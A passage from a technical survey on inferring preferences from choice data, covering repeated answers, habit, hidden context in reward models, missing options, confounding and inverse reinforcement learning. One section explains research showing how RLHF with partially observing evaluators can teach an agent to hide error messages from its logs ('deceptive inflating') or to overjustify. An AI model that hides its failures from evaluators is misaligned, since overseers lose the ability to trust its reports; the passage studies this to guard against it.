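Repeated answers determine $\tau$ through a covariance. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be one person's two forced answers. If they are independent given the person, each has mean $m$ and their product has mean $m^2$. Averaging over people gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = E[m^2] - \mu^2 = \tau.$$

By the same identity, $\tau$ is twice the gap between the rate at which different people disagree and the rate at which a person disagrees with themselves. Two answers disagree with probability $(1 - E[Y_1Y_2])/2$, which is $(1-\mu^2)/2$ for answers from different people and $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$ for answers from the same person. In the random population, both rates are 50%, so $\tau$ is 0. In the split population, different people disagree 50% of the time and a person never disagrees with themselves, so $\tau$ is 1. If half the people choose A 80% of the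 time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, different people disagree 50% of the time and a person disagrees with themselves 32% of the time. The gap is 18 percentage points, so $\tau$ is 0.36.

An observer needs to ask only some people twice. If many single answers have already determined $\mu$, the observer can estimate a $\tau$ of 0.36 with a standard error of about 0.05 by asking 400 people twice. For estimating $\mu$, however, a second answer from the same person is usually less informative than an answer from someone new.

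Repeating a question doesn't reveal the non-binary share, because the answers of someone who tosses a coin each time look like those of someone with noisy preferences. An "I can't choose" button reveals the share directly, provided that it doesn't change how everybody else answers. This condition could fail if some people press the button to save effort. Without the button, even identifying $\mu$ depends on assuming that undecided people are equally likely to pick each option. If they tend to pick whichever option comes first, an observer will overestimate support for that option. Showing the options in a fresh random order each time makes undecided people equally likely to pick each one again.

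Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated populations built to match the theorems. A program had to choose between averaging out the disagreement, personalising, and asking more questions. With forced single answers, it did little better than chance. Adding repeats allowed it to recognise when to personalise, and adding "I can't choose" answers allowed it to recognise when to ask more. It recognised all three cases reliably only when it had both. The simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs per question. With the same values, the paper's worst-case guarantee would require about 9,000 pairs for 95% confidence on a single question, so the guarantee is too cautious for planning a survey.

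### People who remember their first answer

The covariance identity requires the two answers to be independent given the person, which fails when people remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose everyone answers at random the first time, then 36% of people repeat their answer from memory and the rest answer at random again. Then 68% of people give the same answer twice, and $\tau$ appears to be 0.36. The population with 80% and 20% choosers produces every pair of answers with the same frequency, so an observer who ignores memory would wrongly conclude that people have lasting preferences.

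Anything else that affects both answers also contributes to the covariance. If hungry people choose the larger meal twice in one sitting, the covariance includes the effect of their hunger. Boredom lowers the covariance, and if everyone who chose A yesterday wants B today, the covariance is negative. A variance cannot be negative, so a clearly negative estimate is a sign that the assumption has failed.

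Copying an earlier answer is harder when the questions are further apart in time, reworded, or separated by other questions. If agreement falls from 68% after a minute to 52% after a month, most of the original agreement probably didn't come from a lasting preference. It could also have come from a real preference that changed within the month. More repeats on the same day would help to check this.

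### Habit or lasting taste

Economists met this problem when studying work and unemployment. People who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year. In 1981, James Heckman distinguished two explanations. Under *heterogeneity*, people differ in lasting ways, and those prone to unemployment tend to be unemployed in both years. Under *state dependence*, unemployment itself raises the chance of later unemployment, for example because skills fade. Heterogeneity can make past unemployment appear to cause later unemployment, an effect Heckman called spurious state dependence.

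Someone may take the bus every day because they dislike driving, or because they took it yesterday and have got used to it. An agent that moves them to a car makes them worse off in both cases, but only temporarily in the second. The second case is called state dependence, and to represent it the utility function needs a component for the previous choice.

Two choices per person can't separate these explanations without further assumptions, as the copying example shows. Four choices can, under a logit model in which each person has a fixed taste and choosing A rather than B raises A's utility at the next choice by $\gamma$. The test compares how many people choose A, A, B, B with how many choose A, B, A, B. Both sequences start with A, end with B and contain two of each, so without habit a person is equally likely to produce either, whatever their taste. With habit, the first sequence is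 $e^{\gamma}$ times as common as the second. Gary Chamberlain used comparisons of this kind in 1985 to estimate $\gamma$ without assuming anything about how tastes vary between people.

If people with no lasting taste copy their previous answer 36% of the time and otherwise answer at random, about 74 in a thousand will choose A, A, B, B and 16 will choose A, B, A, B, a ratio of about 4.5. In the population with 80% and 20% choosers, the two sequences are equally common. The comparison uses only people who switch, and it assumes that tastes stay fixed, that habit is equally strong in everyone and that only the last choice matters. It would not detect habit in people who settle on their first answer and never change it, because their choices can't be distinguished from those of people with a lasting taste.

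Random variation in past offers can also show whether earlier choices affect later ones. Suppose a canteen gives a random half of its diners a discount on curry in March. If those diners choose curry more often than the other half in April, when everyone pays the same price, their March choices must have affected their April choices, since the two halves had the same tastes on average. The panel data therefore need to record earlier offers as well as choices, and those offers must not have depended on people's tastes.

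### What one utility function represents when people differ

Many datasets contain only one answer per person or don't record who gave each answer, and the analyst fits a single utility function to all the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what this function represents. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's inputs, including who answered, which instructions they followed and any noise in their judgement.

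When all pairs are compared equally often, the usual Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate, as the clone example showed. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify this ranking with the *Borda count*, a voting rule. If choices are free of noise, an option's Borda score is the share of other options that a person ranks below it, averaged over people. A single fitted function therefore measures something like an option's average percentile, which leaves out how strongly people prefer one option to another.

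For example, suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so the fitted function puts B first. Whether B is best on average depends on strength of preference:

| Utilities of A, B, C for the 60% | Utilities of A, B, C for the 40% | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
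| 2, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 1 | 1.2 | 4.6 |

Both rows produce the same choices, but the best option differs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only anonymous comparisons can always rank options by average utility, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and finds that full feedback from each type of user makes it possible to learn the best single policy for the whole population.

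The fitted order matches average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across options, apart from some unusual distributions. This is a strong condition. It fails if a minority cares intensely about one option, and the fitted order can then differ from average utility because the percentile scale compresses extreme utilities. The 2026 paper *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which weak preferences get too much influence relative to strong ones.

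Voters can also exploit the Borda count. If the 60% claim to prefer C to B, B's win rate falls from 70% to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first with 60%. An annotator who knows how the fit works therefore has a reason to misreport.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of utilities to each option instead of one number, then calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between the options' means. In their data, raters had compared chatbot answers, judging half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined.

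Pooling also made the fitted function more likely to favor harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard function scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time when fitted to the harmlessness data and 25% of the time when fitted to the pooled data. In another version of the method, scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution cut the rate from 32% to 13% without reducing accuracy about helpfulness.

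A low $r^2$ is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. Noise within each person and disagreement between people both widen the fitted distributions, and anonymous comparisons can't separate the two.

### Average weights from small offers

Known features and independent noise can make average preferences identifiable after all. *Nonseparable Multinomial Choice Models in Cross-Section and Panel Data* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Newey, 2018) studies how choice probabilities respond to small changes in an offer. The response is an average of people's weights in which people near indifference count most, because their choices are the ones that change. If the noise is independent of people's weights, everyone counts equally when accepting the offer would change almost nothing, so the response is proportional to the plain average. The ratio of the responses to changes in two features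 then gives the ratio of their average weights.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and its designers ask whether users want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The estimated value of this information could depend on how much is offered at once. Suppose each page is worth −1 to 80% of users and +6 to the other 20%, so the average is +0.4. With logit noise, only 41% of users choose a full page, and a single utility function fitted to all users' choices gives the page a value of −0.34. If a tenth of a page is worth a tenth as much to each user, 50.9% choose it, which implies a value of +0.37 per page, close to the true average.

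However, small offers produce choices close to 50–50, so the method needs many answers. If 50.9% of choices favor one option, it takes about 12,000 answers for that share to be two standard errors above half. The method also requires that the offers people see don't depend on their tastes, which fails if people who value free time mostly look at part-time jobs. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that observing people in two periods can help if the distribution of their tastes and noise stays the same over time. The data then identify average effects for people whose offers are the same in both periods, but not for people whose offers differ.

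### One choice among three options

Knowing the average weight isn't enough to know how people differ. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half have weights $\beta$ and half have $-\beta$. In the logit model, this population splits 50–50 on every pairwise choice, whatever $\beta$ is.

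Uneven mixtures have the same problem. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of +2 on some feature and 40% have −2. Any pairwise offer then gets the same acceptance rate as it would if 20% had a weight of +2 and 80% didn't care about the feature. The 40% with −2 cancel out an equal number with +2, leaving a surplus of 20%. The average weight is 0.4 in both populations, which is consistent with what small offers can reveal.

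A choice among three options distinguishes the two populations. If the options have feature values −1, 0 and 1, someone with a weight of +2 or −2 picks the middle option 12% of the time, and someone with a weight of 0 picks it 33% of the time. The middle option's share is therefore 12% in the population with opposing groups and 29% in the other.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari, which shows that one such choice per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights if the number of people is unlimited. The theorem requires logit noise, features that vary freely around zero, weights that are independent of the options shown, and a weight distribution whose tails are not too heavy. The same distinction between pairs and triples holds in the correlated probit theorem, which covers options without known features.

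Alternatively, the observer can use several pairwise choices per person, if it knows which choices came from the same person. Each person's acceptance probabilities then determine that person's weights under the usual rank condition. The number of different offers each person must consider grows with the number of features, so this is impractical when a language model's answers have thousands of features.

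Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each user. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which group each user belongs to and training a language model for each group. For the two opposite personalities, the accuracy of the best resulting model rose from 52% and 55% with pairwise choices to 58% for both with three-way choices. For the third personality, it fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained on more data, with the true groups known, reached 76% and 77% for the opposite personalities and 71% for the third. The improvement for the opposite personalities is in the direction the theory predicts, but most of the gap between their accuracy and that of the models trained with known groups remained.

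### Response times

How long people take to choose can also show how strongly they prefer one option. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches either $b$, and they choose the first, or $-b$, and they choose the second. The total drifts at a rate $v$ equal to the first option's utility minus the second's. The chance of choosing the first option is $1/(1+e^{-2bv})$, so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model.

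The average decision time is $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$, which falls as the preference gets stronger. With $b = 0.5$, the users who lose 1 from a page about grants take 0.23 units of time on average, and the minority who gain 6 take 0.08. The minority's faster answers are evidence that they care more.

Echenique and colleagues turn each answer into an estimate of $v$ whose sign depends on the choice and whose size depends on the response time. They prove that the average of these estimates converges to the average utility difference, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. The threshold $b$ need not be known in advance, because it can be inferred from the fastest answers.

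They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The target was the average of weights estimated separately for each person, and they scored each method by how closely the direction of its weights matched the target's. On anonymous samples of 5,000 choices, the method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 (an error of roughly 4 degrees), while a standard fit to the choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 (roughly 6.5 degrees). The test is only modest support for the method, because both methods did well and the target was itself estimated from choices.

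The theorem assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A careful person with a higher threshold takes longer to choose, so the method would underestimate the strength of their preference. Time spent reading would have a similar effect, which matters when the options are long answers from a language model. The paper does discuss an adjustment for time that isn't spent deciding. Accidental clicks could distort the results more than slow reading, because the fastest answers have the most influence on both $b$ and the average.

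Comparing utilities between people requires an outside assumption, even with response times. The model treats two people who decide equally quickly and consistently as caring equally, which the data can't confirm.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) also use response times to help a model adapt to a new person from a few comparisons, in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They describe this adaptation as impossible with binary choices alone. But their proof concerns a particular one-layer network that applies the same linear formula to everyone's answers, so it doesn't contradict the rank condition.

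## Missing options, false beliefs and other shared causes of error

Collecting more answers reduces the effect of errors that people make independently, but not of errors that many people make for the same reason, such as never having heard of an option.

Suppose 57% of people prefer A to B, and everyone presses the wrong button one time in twenty. Then about 56% choose A. Slips like these pull every share towards 50%, but they can't make a minority look like a majority. An observer who knows the slip rate can correct for them exactly.

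Now suppose that 70% of people choose A, but 30% of people never knew that B existed, and all of those chose A. The people who knew about both options then consist of 40% of the population who chose A and 30% who chose B. What the whole population prefers depends on what the unaware people would have chosen:

| Preference of the unaware 30% | Share of everyone who prefer A | Utility of A minus B (logit) |
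|---|---|---|
| All prefer B | 40% | −0.41 |
| Same as the people who knew about both | 57% | 0.29 |
| All prefer A | 70% | 0.85 |

If awareness is unrelated to preference, the middle row is correct. If the observer doesn't know how they are related, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, so the data don't identify which option the majority prefers. More answers of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. Asking everyone twice wouldn't help either, because people who have never heard of B would choose A both times, which would look like a lasting taste for A.

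To calculate even this range, the observer must know how many people were unaware of B. Otherwise, everyone who chose A may have been unaware of B and would have preferred it, so the true share could be anything from 0% to 70%. The observer could find the number by asking people which options they knew about, or measure the true share directly by telling a random sample about B before they choose.

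### Bounds when choice sets are unknown

In economics, a person's *choice set* is the set of options they actually choose from. Records sometimes omit it, as when a researcher knows which college a student attended but not which ones admitted the student. At other times only the person knows the set, because it depends on which options they are aware of. No computer buyer, for example, is aware of every computer on sale.

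Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, study what an observer can learn about preferences from choices when they know only the minimum size of each person's choice set. If there are $n$ options and everyone considers at least $\kappa$ of them, then at most $n-\kappa$ options are missing, so each person picks one of their $n-\kappa+1$ best. The share of people who choose an option therefore can't exceed the share for whom it is among those best few. Similarly, the share who choose from a group of options can't exceed the share for whom the group contains at least one of those best few. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, these inequalities contain all the information the data provide about preferences. Choice sets may depend on preferences in any way, but $\kappa$ must be at least 2, because observing someone choose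 their only option provides no information about their preferences.

They apply the method to car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the part of each claim that they pay themselves. Suppose a household would pay $\theta$ dollars in extra premium to cut its deductible by one dollar, and that it can choose among three deductibles:

| Deductible chosen | Premium | $\theta$ if the household considered all three | $\theta$ if it may have missed one |
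|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $150 | below 0.08 | below 0.107 |
| $500 | $190 | 0.08 to 0.16 | any value |
| $250 | $230 | above 0.16 | above 0.107 |

The last column comes from comparing the $250 and $1,000 deductibles, since choosing the lower one costs an extra $80 in premium and reduces the deductible by $750. A household that picked $500 may have missed either of the other options, so we can't infer anything about $\theta$ from its choice. If 30% of households pick $1,000 and 20% pick $250, the share with $\theta$ above 0.107 is between 20% and 70%. The cutoff depends on the premiums, so premiums that vary independently of taste give bounds at many points of the distribution of $\theta$.

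Some choices make sense only if an option was missing. Suppose cutting the deductible from $250 to $200 costs $15, and cutting it further to $100 costs another $10. Anyone willing to pay 30 cents per dollar for the first cut should also pay 10 cents per dollar for the second, so nobody who considered all three deductibles would choose $200. Assuming that every household considered at least three deductibles, Barseghyan and colleagues find that more than three in four households made choices that only a limited choice set can explain, and they attribute this partly to suboptimal choices like the one above. Allowing for limited choice sets also makes households look much less averse to risk. At least a quarter are effectively risk neutral, whereas some earlier studies of insurance reported implausibly high risk aversion.

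The figure of three in four depends on a model in which households differ only in risk aversion and choice sets. The model has no separate term for slips, so it would count a household that ticked the wrong box as one that had missed an option.

When people teach robots by example, their choice sets are also unknown. If someone walks the long way round because they don't know about a shortcut, a robot that assumes they knew about it will infer that they dislike it. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan found in 2020 that some wrong assumptions about the choice set make no difference on average, while others lead the robot to believe the opposite of what it should.

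Including an option the person never had creates false evidence that they dislike it, but leaving out an option they did have can be harmless. If the logit model holds, the observer can drop that option, along with every choice of it, and still estimate the other utilities correctly because of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Variation that makes the answer unique

To get a single answer rather than a range, researchers usually assume that everyone considers every option. Others assume that choice sets are unrelated to preferences, or look for something that changes choice sets without changing preferences. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, warns that researchers often make such assumptions because they want a unique answer rather than because the data or theory support them. She points out that a hidden trait can affect both choice sets and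 preferences. For example, a family's religion may influence which schools it considers and which it prefers.

Advertising can change how many people know about an option. Suppose a second town has the same preferences, but after a campaign only 10% of its people are unaware of B, and 65% choose A. By the same reasoning as before, between 55% and 65% prefer A. This narrows the first town's range of 40% to 70% and shows that a majority prefers A. A campaign that reached everybody would give the exact share. The method fails if the campaign also makes B more attractive, which is usually a goal of advertising.

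Price changes can reveal how many people are unaware of an option. Suppose sellers in the first town keep cutting the price of B. If the low price doesn't make more people aware of B, eventually everyone who knows about B takes it, and the share choosing A settles at the 30% who don't. Each cut attracts the aware people whose valuation of B lies between the old price and the new one. If awareness is unrelated to taste, dividing their numbers by 0.7 gives the distribution of valuations in the whole population. If awareness may be related to taste, the price cuts still reveal how many people are unaware, but not what those people prefer.

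Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, use price variation to identify attitudes to risk when households consider only some of the 30 combinations of a collision deductible and a comprehensive deductible (for theft, fire and so on). The insurer's premiums for different deductibles rise and fall together within each kind of cover, so the price of one deductible never changes alone. But collision premiums vary independently of comprehensive premiums. Barseghyan and Molinari assume that a household has the same attitude to risk in both kinds of cover, and prove that, if premiums vary enough, choices identify the distribution of risk attitudes without assuming a formula for its shape.

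This unique answer requires a stronger assumption than the earlier bounds did. The population may contain two types of household, which evaluate risk by different theories, and the types may consider different options. But within each type, the options a household considers can't depend on how risk-averse it is. The assumption fails if cautious households never look at high deductibles.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

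A chooser's false beliefs about what an option contains can mislead an observer as much as a missing option. Such beliefs matter in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer, because these evaluators may see only part of the behaviour.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model evaluators who see an observation $o$, such as a log file, and form a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about the sequence of events $s$ behind it. If $G(s)$ is the true value of that sequence to them, they judge the log by its expected value

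$$\bar{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

and then choose between logs by the logit formula. The noise in their choices averages out. The error in $\bar{G}$ doesn't, because it comes from the log, and everyone with the same belief who reads that log makes the same error.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a program that needs it. The agent can run the second step in a way that hides error messages. If stopping after the driver is worth 0, a visible failure might be worth −5 and a hidden failure −6, because nobody can fix a fault they don't know about. When the log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Evaluators who think a hidden failure is 20% likely value this log at $0.2 \times (-6) = -1.2$. A learner that assumes their choices reflect what actually happened therefore scores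 a hidden failure well above a visible one, and learns to hide errors.

An agent benefits from hiding a failure unless evaluators think a hidden failure is more than 5/6 likely. But if they think it is 90% likely, they value the short log at −5.4, which is worse than a visible failure. An agent that should stop after the driver will then attempt a hopeless installation to show that it has hidden nothing.

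Lang and colleagues call the hiding *deceptive inflating* and the costly display *overjustification*. They prove that if each sequence of events always produces the same log, any suboptimal behaviour that RLHF favours must involve deceptive inflating, overjustification or both.

### When known beliefs remove the ambiguity

A learner that knows the evaluators' beliefs can try to work backwards from $\bar{G}$ to $G$. Lang and colleagues show exactly when this is possible. Write $B$ for the matrix of beliefs and $\Gamma$ for the matrix that adds up the rewards of the individual steps. The choices determine $G$, apart from a constant, if and only if

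$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}.$$

In words, any change in the step rewards that alters the value of some sequence of events must also change the expected value of at least one log. This is the same rank condition as before, with the evaluators' beliefs in place of the features of an offer.

In one of their examples, the ambiguity disappears because the total value is a sum over steps. An agent installs the programming language Python and may then install an add-on. The add-on's installer reports only errors, so a log that mentions only Python could mean success or that the agent stopped. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, failing to install the add-on without Python is worth −1, and failing after installing Python is worth 0. All three produce unambiguous logs. A failed attempt therefore costs 1, so Python alone must be worth 1. If evaluators think success is 50% likely when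 they see the short log, and their choices imply a value of 3.5 for it, the learner can solve

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times x = 3.5$$

and conclude that a successful installation is worth $x = 6$.

The ambiguity remains in the example with hidden errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the choices. Suppose evaluators consider the two equally likely and each has a true value of 5. Values of 0 for success with messages on and 10 for success with messages off fit the choices equally well. If installation succeeds half the time, the true average value is 0 for leaving the messages on and −0.5 for switching them off. Under the wrong values, these averages become −2.5 and 2, so the learner switches the messages off.

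Making hidden failures more harmful doesn't remove the problem, because the learner can also assign a higher value to hidden success. If a hidden failure were worth −1,000, values of −1,990 and 2,000 for the two kinds of success would still fit, and the agent would still hide its errors. Values that fit the data perfectly can therefore lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. Showing evaluators whether the messages were on would let them distinguish the two kinds of success.

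The learner will never know people's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But a five-point error in the assumed belief matters more in some cases than in others. If the learner in the Python example assumes a belief of 55% when the truth is 50%, it infers a value of 5.5 instead of 6. If it assumes 10% when the truth is 5%, it infers 3.5, because evaluators who think success is unlikely provide little evidence about its value.

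### Modelling evaluators' beliefs as features

Few people form probabilities over whole sequences of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to describe beliefs by *features* instead, such as how strongly an evaluator believes that a program works. They cite a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for this belief could attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

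Suppose the value of a program is a weighted sum of two features, whether it works and whether it is well documented. Evaluators look only at the documentation, and believe that every well-documented program works and every poorly documented one doesn't. The believed features are then always (1, 1) or (0, 0), so feedback determines only the sum of the weights. Weights of (5, 1) and (1, 5) fit the feedback equally well, but they give a broken, well-documented program, (0, 1), values of 1 and 5 respectively. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the believed features span all the combinations that can actually occur. Showing evaluators failed tests for some well-documented programs would achieve this. Even misleading test results would work, because the condition concerns only what evaluators believe, as long as the learner knew what evaluators concluded from them.

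The learner also doesn't need the evaluators' own list of features. It can use any belief model that can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, provided that the model it uses leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, assuming that a linear map can translate these into human concepts. The proposal is theoretical, and the assumption is hard to check where it matters most, on behaviour that people can't evaluate. The learner can't infer the beliefs from the feedback alone, because choices don't separate what people want from how they decide.

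### Circumstances that affect both the offer and the choice

Even when people know and understand all their options, an observer can misjudge their preferences if a hidden circumstance affects both what they are offered and what they choose, a problem called *confounding*. Suppose an observer wants to know how much flexible hours matter to people deciding whether to work past 65. Half the population enjoys work, but the records don't show who does.

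| | Have flexible hours | Keep working with flexible hours | Keep working without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy work | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Don't enjoy work | 20% | 40% | 30% |

Flexible hours raise the chance that people keep working by 10 percentage points, both among those who enjoy work and among those who don't. But people who enjoy work are also more likely to look for jobs with flexible hours, so 72% of people with flexible hours keep working, compared with 38% of the others. The apparent effect is therefore 34 points. A logit model fitted to these shares gives flexible hours a utility of 1.4, when the correct value is about 0.5 in each group.

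The usual random utility model rules out confounding by assuming that the random part of utility is independent of the features on offer. Molinari explains that without this assumption, many combinations of utilities and hidden tastes reproduce the same choices. A good fit is therefore no evidence against confounding. If an estimated effect changes a lot when the observer adds information about people's circumstances, that is a warning sign of confounding.

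### Random offers, outside variation and stated choices

The most reliable remedy is to assign the offers at random. If a coin flip decided who got flexible hours, each group would be equally common among people with and without them, and 60% would keep working with flexible hours, compared with 50% without. The observer wouldn't need to know which hidden circumstance mattered. But randomizing isn't always practical or ethical, and people don't always accept what they are assigned. Randomization also doesn't correct false beliefs, since people can misunderstand a randomly chosen offer as easily as any other.

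Sometimes an outside event changes the offers for reasons unrelated to taste. Suppose a law raises the share of people with flexible hours by 40 points in some regions, and the share who keep working rises by 4 points. Dividing 4 by 40 gives the correct effect of 10 points, provided that the law affects retirement only through hours. If people respond differently to flexible hours, the ratio applies only to those whose hours the law changed. Molinari describes a more general method that uses such outside variables, known as instruments. Without further assumptions, it narrows the utilities to a set of possible values rather than a single value.

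A third approach is to ask people what they would do. Economists have long distrusted such *stated preferences*, because people often do something else when the time comes. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, propose to use the answers to sort people, not to predict their behaviour. Suppose people who enjoy work say there is a 90% chance that they would stay without flexible hours, and the others say 50%. Both groups exaggerate, since the true figures are 70% and 30%. But the answers reveal who belongs to which group, so the observer can compare people who gave the same answer and then average over the whole population:

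$$\text{with flexible hours: } \tfrac{1}{2}(80\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40\%) = 60\%, \qquad \text{without: } \tfrac{1}{2}(70\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(30\%) = 50\%.$$

The difference is again 10 points. The method works only if the hidden trait accounts for all of the confounding and stays the same between the survey and the decision, and if people with different traits give different answers. It fails if people who dislike work also say 90% because that sounds better. For comparison, each trait group must include some people with flexible hours and some without. If several hidden traits matter, the survey needs at least as many hypothetical scenarios as traits. *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (Méango, 2023) shows that the approach can also allow for random errors in people's answers.

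Researchers often collect stated and actual choices from different people, because a survey may influence the decisions of those who take it. The observer then knows how many people with flexible hours would say 90% and how many kept working, but not whether they were the same people. Méango and colleagues derive the exact bounds for this case. With the numbers above, the share who would keep working is between 45% and 83% if everyone had flexible hours, and between 24% and 61% if nobody did.

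| Data | Effect of flexible hours, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Actual choices, ignoring hidden tastes | 34 |
| Actual choices, with no assumption about hidden tastes | −33 to 67 |
| Randomly assigned hours | 10 |
| Actual and stated choices from the same people | 10 |
| Actual and stated choices from different people | −16 to 59 |

Separate surveys therefore narrow the range here, but not enough even to tell whether the effect is positive or negative. Further assumptions can narrow it more. For example, if people who say 90% are at least as likely to keep working as people who say 50%, the upper limit falls from 59 to 34.

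Méango and colleagues applied the matched version to a survey of older Americans. In 2016 the survey asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor, and in 2018 it recorded their actual health and work. Taken literally, the stated answers imply that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 points. Actual choices imply a smaller effect, and using the stated answers to control for hidden differences barely changes that estimate. They conclude that people's misstatements matter more here than confounding, assuming that the answers capture the relevant hidden traits. That change would also be small if the answers had failed to capture those traits, and this comparison can't rule that out.

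## Inferring utility from sequences of actions

Someone who works late tonight will be tired tomorrow, which will affect whether they work late again. When each choice changes the situation for the next, an observer can't analyse each choice separately. To infer a reward function from such behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning also models how the situation changes.

### States, actions and policies

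The standard model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the person is in a *state*, which describes everything that affects what happens next, and picks an *action*. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of the same reward now.

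Suppose a person is either rested or tired each day and either works late or goes home. Working late makes them tired the next day, and going home makes them rested. Their record shows that they work late on 73% of rested days and 27% of tired days.

Successive choices in this record are dependent, since working late today makes working late tomorrow much less likely. But if the model is right, each choice is an independent draw from the policy given the current state. The observer can therefore sort the record by state and count how often the person takes each action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that these frequencies converge to the policy if every state keeps recurring. This happens if the person sometimes takes every action and can get from any state to any other.

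The precision depends on the number of visits to each state, not on the length of the record. If the person were tired only one day in fifty, a record of 1,000 days would contain about 20 tired days, and the 27% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Some states don't recur. Most people retire only once, so an observer studying retirement has to pool many people's records, and lasting differences between those people become a problem again.

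### Immediate reward or a better future

Knowing a person's policy exactly is not enough to determine their reward function. For example, they may go home because they enjoy the evening or because they want to be rested tomorrow.

Cao and colleagues consider someone whose choices are noisy but who looks ahead. Let $f(s,a)$ be the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, let $T(s'|s,a)$ be the transition probabilities, and let $V(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$, counting everything that follows. The total value of an action is

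$$Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

The person chooses by the logit formula, with $Q$ in place of utility and $\lambda$ as the size of the noise. Cao and colleagues derive this rule from entropy regularisation, a bonus for varied behaviour, but Gumbel noise at every step produces the same choice probabilities.

Their first theorem describes every reward function that could explain a policy $\pi$ in which each action has a positive probability. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward function that produces the policy $\pi$ and makes $v$ the true values of the states:

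$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s).$$

The theorem does not restrict $v$, so the policy alone provides no information about how much the person values being in one state rather than another.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to learn. The four action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy gives three independent numbers per state, or 30 in total. This leaves 10 degrees of freedom, one for the value of each state. One of these, shifting all the values equally, is harmless because it only adds the same constant to every reward.

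In the example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, and let $D$ be the value of being rested minus the value of being tired. The log-odds of working late are 1 on rested days and −1 on tired days. By the theorem, the immediate reward for working late minus the immediate reward for going home is $1 + 0.9D$ on rested days and $-1 + 0.9D$ on tired days.

| $D$ | Immediate advantage of working late, rested | Immediate advantage of working late, tired | Works late if every day is a rested day |
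|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 73% |
| 1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 87% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 94% |

If $D = 0$, the person likes working when rested and likes going home when tired. If $D = 2$, they would always rather work, and go home only to be rested the next day. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, and a longer record wouldn't distinguish them. The last column shows that their predictions differ if the person starts waking up rested whatever they did the night before.

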